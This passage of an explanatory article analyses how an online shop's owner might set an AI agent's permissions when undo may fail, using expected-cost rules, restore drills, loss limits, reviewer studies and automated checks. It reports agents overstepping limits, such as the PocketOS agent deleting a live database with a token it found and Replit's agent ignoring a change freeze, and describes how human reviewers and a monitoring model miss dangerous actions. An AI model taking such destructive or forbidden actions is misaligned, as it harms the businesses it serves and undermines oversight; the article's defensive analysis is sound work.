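An operator can calculate this before the agent starts. Suppose the shop's agent has eight tools, which let it read orders, read stock levels, read reviews, save drafts, tag products, send emails, issue refunds and delete databases. The first five count as harmless or reversible, so the ratio is 5/8, or about 0.63.

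The ratio is a poor measure of danger because it counts every tool equally, regardless of how much damage each can do. If the owner adds five more tools for reading reports, the ratio rises to 10/13, or 0.77, but the agent can still delete a database.

The ratio *ρ* also ignores how often the agent uses each tool. Zhai and colleagues claim that a run of *n* steps should include at least (1 − *ρ*) × *n* steps that cause some unavoidable loss if someone later changes the instructions, but this follows only if agents use all their tools equally often. One of their examples is a 15-step plan for an event, with a ratio of 0.25. By their formula, it should have at least 11 such steps, but it has at most seven, because the first eight are harmless or reversible.

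In their simulated tasks, an agent that rolled back to the earliest conflict produced work rated 3.70 out of 5 when the ratio was 1, but 3.06 when it was 0.75. Lower ratios made little further difference, with ratings of 2.84 at 0.5 and 2.92 at 0.25. The ratio therefore seems more useful for warning that a task includes some hard-to-correct actions than for ranking tasks by how hard they are to correct.

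### The same call under different conditions

All three designs rely on someone's description of a tool, even when they also check arguments or the state of a database. Waghmare and Sufi's classes assume that a call does what was requested in a known environment. That assumption failed when the script followed links out of a Windows test folder and when the Prisma comparison wiped a live database. A rule that checks arguments would have caught the Prisma command only if it could match the address in the command to that database.

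Recoverability also depends on the provider. A Railway employee said API deletions were permanent shortly before the company reversed one for PocketOS, and Railway later added a grace period for such deletions. An "irreversible" label on them would have become outdated even if the tool had not changed.

Retention settings, which determine how long a system keeps old copies, can change just as easily. The agent cutting the shop's cloud bill might shorten the retention period from 30 days to one, because storing old copies costs money. Setting the period back to 30 days won't bring back copies the system has already discarded, so the change is less reversible than it looks. Until someone notices it, many other actions will also be harder to undo.

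Recoverability depends on timing even when no setting changes. The owner can fully reverse a wrong price that nobody has seen, but once a customer has ordered at that price, the owner can only compensate for the error.

A correct label doesn't guarantee that the recovery will work either. The control panel built by Yang and colleagues marks actions as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and it can carry out a rollback. Six of their automated trials required the panel to restore the protected earlier state, and it did so in four.

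More current information would make recoverability easier to judge. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) proposed letting a client send the intended arguments to a server and receive a more specific description before the call runs. A hosting provider could then report the grace period for a particular volume, though the owner would still have to trust the provider's answer. The proposal was still a draft in April 2026, when Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* listed it for discussion, along with the question of whether hints should be able to change between calls.

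### Labels that a test can refute

Waghmare and Sufi's best reply to these objections is that a declared recovery path can be tested. They want each label to identify what the action affects, who has the authority to restore it, what information has been saved, how to recover it and under what conditions the recovery works. Someone can then check the label by trying the recovery.

Their own experiments tested the registry's labels for six tools. The registry rated a Git commit as restorable, but an undo failed after a merge, so this label needs an extra condition. It rated creating a database table as compensable because deleting the table may leave something behind. A test supported that label when deleting a table with automatic numbering left an empty internal table. A hint that only marks a tool as "destructive" can't be tested this way because it doesn't identify a recovery to try.

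The owner's belief that "orders-old" can be restored is too vague to test until the owner writes it down as a specific claim, such as "The owner can restore this database from the midnight copy within four hours, losing at most one day of orders." A single restore drill would refute that claim if the midnight job had left out the database.

A successful test supports the label only for the conditions it covered, so the owner should record the date and the route used, and repeat the test after changing a provider or a retention setting. If testing every tool is too much work for a small shop, the owner could start with the tools the agent may use without asking, because a wrong label does less damage when a person must approve the call.

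## How should permissions be set when undo may fail?

The shop's owner has to decide what the agent may do without asking, without ever being certain that an undo will work. That decision depends on how likely the undo is to work, how much the shop loses if the undo fails, and how much a person's approval would help. The owner needs only rough numbers to see which of these matters most.

### Four steps in a successful undo

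Recoverability, *r*, is a probability, and for a deletion it depends on four steps succeeding. The percentages below are made up for illustration, and each assumes that the steps above it succeeded.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| An intact copy exists | 98% |
| Someone notices the mistake before the copy expires | 95% |
| Someone with the authority to restore the copy is available | 97% |
| The restore finishes in time | 90% |
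| All four (*r*) | 81% |

No single step looks alarming, but together they cause nearly one undo in five to fail. The owner can't just multiply general averages for the four steps, because the steps affect one another. If someone notices a mistake late, the only remaining copy may be an old one on slow storage, which makes the restore less likely to finish in time.

Google's *Data Integrity*, a chapter of the company's book on running large services, shows how an undo can fail even when a copy exists. The hardest of 19 data recoveries at Google involved slow damage that people discovered weeks or months after the release of the faulty software. In Google's experience, most data problems come to light within 60 days. A 48-hour grace period like Railway's would end too early for many of them.

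The chapter also describes an email provider whose users lost access to their mail for more than a week. The provider announced that the mail was gone for good, then recovered it several days later. By then, its users had moved to other accounts. Google suggests 24 hours as a starting point for deciding when data has been unavailable for too long. By that standard, PocketOS's undo failed, even though Railway returned all the data.

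### When the agent should ask

Five more quantities are needed to compare acting alone with asking first:

- *p* is the probability that the action is a mistake.
- *L* is the loss if the undo fails.
- *C* is the cost of a mistake that someone successfully undoes, including downtime and lost work.
- *d* is the share of mistakes that a reviewer catches.
- *A* is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts alone, mistakes cost the shop an average of *p* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rC*] per action. If it asks, the shop pays *A* every time, and only the mistakes that the reviewer misses do harm. The average cost is then *A* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rC*]. Acting alone is cheaper when

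*p* × *d* × [(1 − *r*)*L* + *rC*] < *A*

The left side is the average loss that a reviewer would prevent by checking one action.

*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) traces the idea behind this rule to earlier research on interfaces that choose between acting, asking and doing nothing by comparing expected benefits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule that is easier to apply, under which an agent asks for approval if its confidence is low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a spending limit. However, this rule treats *r* as either zero or one, and it requires approval for every irreversible action, however trivial.

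Now suppose that one action in 1,000 is a mistake, a reviewer catches half of the mistakes, and asking costs $2. A failed undo costs $1,000,000 and a successful one costs $1,000. These inputs are illustrative, not measurements. Dividing *A* by *p* × *d* gives $2 / 0.0005 = $4,000, so the agent should act alone only if a mistake costs less than $4,000 on average:

(1 − *r*) × $1,000,000 + *r* × $1,000 < $4,000

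This holds when *r* is above 996,000/999,000, or about 99.7%. Each of the four steps would have to succeed about 99.92% of the time to reach that level.

At the 81% in the table, an agent acting alone would cost the shop about $191 per action. A reviewer would reduce this to about $97, including the cost of asking, but that may still be more than the action is worth. The rule only compares acting alone with asking first, so the owner must separately consider not letting the agent act at all.

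An undo can cost too much even when it works. Restoring the midnight copy after a deletion at 6 p.m. would lose 360 orders, and the shop would miss another 80 during the four-hour restore. If each order would have earned $20, the total loss is $8,800, which is above the $4,000 limit. So even a midnight backup that never failed wouldn't justify letting the agent delete the live database on its own. Hourly copies might, because they would reduce *C*.

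The $2 cost of asking includes more than the time a person takes to answer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) timed people without a software background as they supervised a simulated agent. Those who had to decide on all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds in total, or about eight seconds per action. At $50 an hour, eight seconds costs 11 cents. If that were the whole cost, the limit would be $220, and the agent should always ask, because even a successful undo would cost more than that.

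But asking also delays the work. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) therefore counts the person's time and the expected wait separately. In its model, an agent can first look for the answer itself and ask only after several failed searches. PocketOS's agent, for example, could have checked which systems used the volume before deleting it.

The rule also assumes that the owner cares only about average cost. If losing $1,000,000 would close the shop, the owner has good reason to be more cautious than the average implies.

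### How many drills it takes

Suppose the owner wants to use restore drills to show that *r* is at least 99.7%, so that undo fails at most 0.3% of the time. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. The owner therefore needs about 1,000 drills with no failures.

The shortcut works because it accounts for the chance that a run of clean drills was luck. If undo failed 0.3% of the time, the chance of 1,000 successes in a row would be about 5% (0.997^1,000). The chance of 100 in a row would be 74%, so 100 clean drills would be only weak evidence that the failure rate is below 0.3%.

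At one drill a day, 1,000 drills take almost three years. By then the shop may well have changed its provider, database or backup settings. Agents that modify their own instructions or tools raise the same problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that a modified version should be tested again, because the old results describe a different system. Likewise, if the owner repairs the backup job after a failed drill, the count of clean drills should go back to zero.

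The calculation assumes that drills are independent. Ten restores of the same copy on the same afternoon provide evidence closer to that of one drill than of ten. Drills may also never reveal a common-cause failure that occurs once every few years.

It also assumes that the drills resemble real failures. A drill that the owner starts doesn't test whether anyone would notice a mistake, because the owner already knows about it. Someone could test this by removing a dummy order without warning and timing how long the staff take to notice. A drill on a quiet morning also doesn't test whether the person with the password would answer the phone on a Saturday night.

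Drills are still useful. In February 2011, Gmail lost a large amount of users' data, and Google had to restore it from tape. Google had simulated such restores many times, so it could estimate how long the work would take, and it recovered more than 99% of the data within the estimated time. But a small company can't prove 99.7% with drills in any reasonable time, so it needs a way to manage with a lower figure.

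### Limiting the loss

The owner can instead reduce *L*, the largest possible loss. The table shows how the required recoverability falls as *L* falls, with the other inputs unchanged.

| Largest loss (*L*) | *r* needed to act alone | Clean drills needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 99.7% | About 1,000 |
| $100,000 | 97.0% | About 100 |
| $10,000 | 66.7% | 8 |
| $4,000 or less | None | None |

With a limit of $10,000, undo has to work only two times out of three. If it worked exactly that often, the chance of eight successes in a row would be about 4%, so eight successful drills would show with 95% confidence that it works more often than that. The rule of three gives nine drills, but an exact calculation is better for such small numbers. The owner could finish eight drills in just over a week, though a rare shared failure is unlikely to occur in that time.

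At $20 an order, $10,000 is 500 orders. The shop could let the agent delete the records of up to 500 orders a day and require a person's approval for anything beyond that. The limit must apply to the day's total because one misunderstanding can produce hundreds of small actions, such as halving 400 prices one at a time.

A program outside the model has to enforce the limit. Replit's agent ignored an instruction to freeze all changes, and an agent could ignore the limit too if it were only an instruction. The shop could keep the provider's full credential in a small program that forwards the agent's requests, counts the records they would delete and stops at 500. Counting records isn't enough, because a single wrong tax setting could affect every order, so actions like that need their own limits.

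### Other measures

A limit on deletion speed gives people time to notice a mistake while most of the data still exists. Atlassian's script had deleted all 883 sites before the company started its major-incident process. At 50 deletions an hour, at least 833 sites would still have existed at that point. Deleting 883 sites that really were unwanted would have taken most of a day at that rate, but the delay seems acceptable for work that people do so rarely.

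Speed limits suit the way experienced users supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding tool, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Relying on interruptions is reasonable for slow work, but nobody can interrupt a deletion that finishes in nine seconds.

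A grace period should cover every way of deleting data, including the API and commands inside the database. Google combines two kinds. In "soft deletion", an application hides the data and an authorised administrator can restore it. In "lazy deletion", the storage system keeps the data for up to a few weeks after the application deletes it. Google found that its most devastating sudden deletions came from developers writing deletion programs for code they didn't know well. It recommends interfaces that make it hard for such programs to bypass the grace period.

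A longer grace period isn't always better, because customers may have a right to have their data destroyed. In a talk on deletion systems, Netflix engineers Arvind and Liu included keeping deleted data deleted as part of safe deletion. An owner who can't extend the grace period can try to notice mistakes sooner. Gmail runs daily checks that detect inconsistencies in its data within 24 hours. If the shop ran a similar check, a 48-hour grace period would leave it a day to act.

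At least one backup copy should be out of reach of the agent's credentials. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, recommends secure read-only backups and warns that without controls "there may be nothing left to reverse". A log of the agent's actions doesn't replace such a copy, because it can show that the agent deleted row 512 without containing what was in the row.

Restore drills should use the agent's actual actions. Veeam's *What Is AI Rollback?* advises companies to rehearse reversing a real agent action, and calls an untested recovery path "a guess". For the shop, this means giving the agent a test copy of the database, having it delete the copy with its usual tool and credential, and then trying to restore the data.

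Finally, the agent's permission should lapse if the recovery drills stop. Google recommends an alert that fires when a recovery test stops reporting success, and the shop could connect that alert to the agent's permissions. In Tallam's design for controlling agents, each permission has an expiry date, and an action goes ahead only if every relevant check approves it. The shop could let the agent delete records for 30 days after each clean drill, or until somebody changes the backup settings. The owner would then have a reason to run the next drill, because without it the agent would go back to asking for approval.

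### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

The worked example assumes that a reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Two studies from 2026 give very different figures.

In Yan's simulation, people who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond what they had asked for. For example, 12 of 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old timesheet that had nothing to do with the task. Yan described each action in plain language, and out-of-bounds actions were frequent, at seven of the 18.

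Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks and approved the agent's commands. At one point the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

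The lower figure is probably closer to real use. If one action in 1,000 is a mistake, reviewing requests is far duller than it was for Yan's participants. The testers may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs. But users of Claude Code also approve 97% of real permission prompts, though that alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of those requests are presumably harmless.

Reviewers tire, so each unnecessary prompt can make them less reliable on the next one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who was perfect for the first 25 requests and then became steadily less reliable. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows directly from the assumed fatigue. Anthropic's test supports the assumption that reviewers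 get worse, but even its fresh testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so rest alone won't fix the problem.

With *d* at 13.6%, the recoverability needed in the $1,000,000 example falls from 99.7% to 98.6%. A worse reviewer makes acting alone look more attractive because asking helps less, even though the action is just as dangerous. An owner in this position should improve the review or reduce the possible loss before giving the agent more freedom.

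### Better ways to ask

A useful approval prompt shows what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether someone can recover from the action. The shop's owner probably wouldn't have approved the deletion if the prompt had shown that "orders-old" had received an order two minutes earlier and that nobody had ever tested its backup.

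People also seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, but only 3% of individual permission requests. Some of them presumably want a different approach, so not every rejected plan is a caught mistake. Still, one question about a whole clean-up is easier to think about than 50 questions about its steps.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, slowing approvals down, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the work they approve. A large company can do all three, but a shop with one owner can only slow approvals down, for example by requiring the owner to type the name of a database before the agent may delete it.

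Letting people write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. Another group in Yan's study set rules in advance that allowed actions such as spending money or deleting files, banned them, or made the agent ask first. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the out-of-bounds actions that the agent asked about. Overall, they blocked fewer out-of-bounds actions than the people who decided on every action. A fixed limit of 500 orders a day avoids this problem below the limit, because nobody has to decide on those orders.

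An automated check can catch more dangerous commands than a tired person. Claude Code's "auto mode" uses a second model to review the agent's actions, and it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in Anthropic's test. The testers caught only six that the check had missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943. In the $1,000,000 example, adding a reviewer as inattentive as these testers after the check would be worth $2 only if *r* were below about 65%. With *r* at that level, the mistakes the check misses would still cost an average of $39 per action, so the shop would need a lower limit or a better review rather than another prompt of the same kind.

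Anthropic makes the product and has an interest in showing that it needs less supervision. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports a weaker result on real cases in which the agent had overstepped, with the check missing 17% of 52 such actions, or about nine. In most of these misses, the check identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. For everything else, an automated check is so cheap that it should run even when undo is reliable. In the worked example, a check that costs a cent and catches 89% of mistakes prevents an average loss of at least 89 cents per action.

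### The cost of caution

Every permission prompt delays work that is usually correct. Anthropic reports that auto mode users at business customers that adopted it produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Some of the gap may exist because busier programmers are more likely to turn auto mode on, and more pull requests don't always mean more useful work. Still, hundreds of interruptions a day probably slow programmers down.

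Strict rules can also lead people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or turned off approval prompts for shell commands. Approval catches no mistakes for a user who has switched it off. A rule that requires approval ten times a week and stays on protects the shop better than one that requires it 100 times a day until the owner disables it.

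Refusing to use an agent also carries risk, because people make mistakes too. A person emptied GitLab's database, and another paid out bitcoins instead of Korean won at Bithumb. We can't tell from public incidents whether people or agents make such mistakes more often, because nobody counts the deletions that went well. Agents work much faster, and many copies of one model may make the same mistake, so the damage can spread further. But limits and grace periods protect against mistakes by both people and agents, and it makes little sense to let a new employee delete in one command what an agent can't.

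### Four views on how much autonomy to allow

Many companies, including Veeam in its advice on rollback, say that agents should take reversible actions without approval. Anthropic had a model classify almost a million tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible, so an agent following this rule would ask for approval eight times in 1,000 actions. But the model judged each call in isolation and couldn't test any backups, so the other 99.2% are only assumed to be reversible. The rule also requires approval for irreversible actions that could do little harm, such as sending a thank-you email.

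Another view is that autonomy should depend on severity. The cyber agencies' May 2026 guidance, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, ties human approval to severity. This approach fits the decision rule better. In the worked example, an agent may act alone whenever the loss can't exceed $4,000, even if undo never works. An owner can also cap losses today, whereas recoverability takes months to measure.

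However, it is hard to judge from a request how severe the damage could be. Deleting "orders-old", for example, looked like tidying up. The owner should therefore base the limit on the worst that the agent's tools and credentials could do, not on what the agent says it intends. Where the possible loss is large and nobody can reduce it, the owner has to base the limit on whether the damage can be undone. Otherwise, the agent will ask for approval even when someone could easily fix a mistake.

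A stricter view is that agents shouldn't touch live systems at all. The same guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to critical systems. A ban on live access is right when a mistake would be ruinous and nobody has tested the undo, as with the shop's live orders today. The ban has to cover credentials as well as tasks, because PocketOS's agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that could delete the live database. Agents can still help by preparing changes for a person to review and approve, as Grigorev's agent now does.

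Companies that sell recovery products, including Veeam, Snowflake and HYCU, tend to present recovery as the main remedy for agents' mistakes. They are right that mistakes will happen. Veeam's product page *Agent Commander* calls them inevitable and says that resilience ultimately protects the business. In *When Your AI Agent Has a Bad Day*, Ramadoss writes for Snowflake that leaders should ask what state their systems will be in when an agent errs, not whether the agent is trustworthy. HYCU's *AI Resilience Part 5* adds that reversing one action isn't enough if other programs have already used the wrong data.

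The worked example suggests that improving recovery helps less than limiting the possible loss. With $1,000,000 at risk, raising the chance of recovery (*r*) from 81% to 90% would cut the average cost of letting the agent act alone from about $191 to $101 per action. Limiting the loss to $10,000 would cut it to less than $3, even with *r* still at 81%. Some harm, such as the leak of a customer list, can't be undone by any backup. But better recovery also helps with mistakes that no limit on the agent would prevent, including the owner's own.
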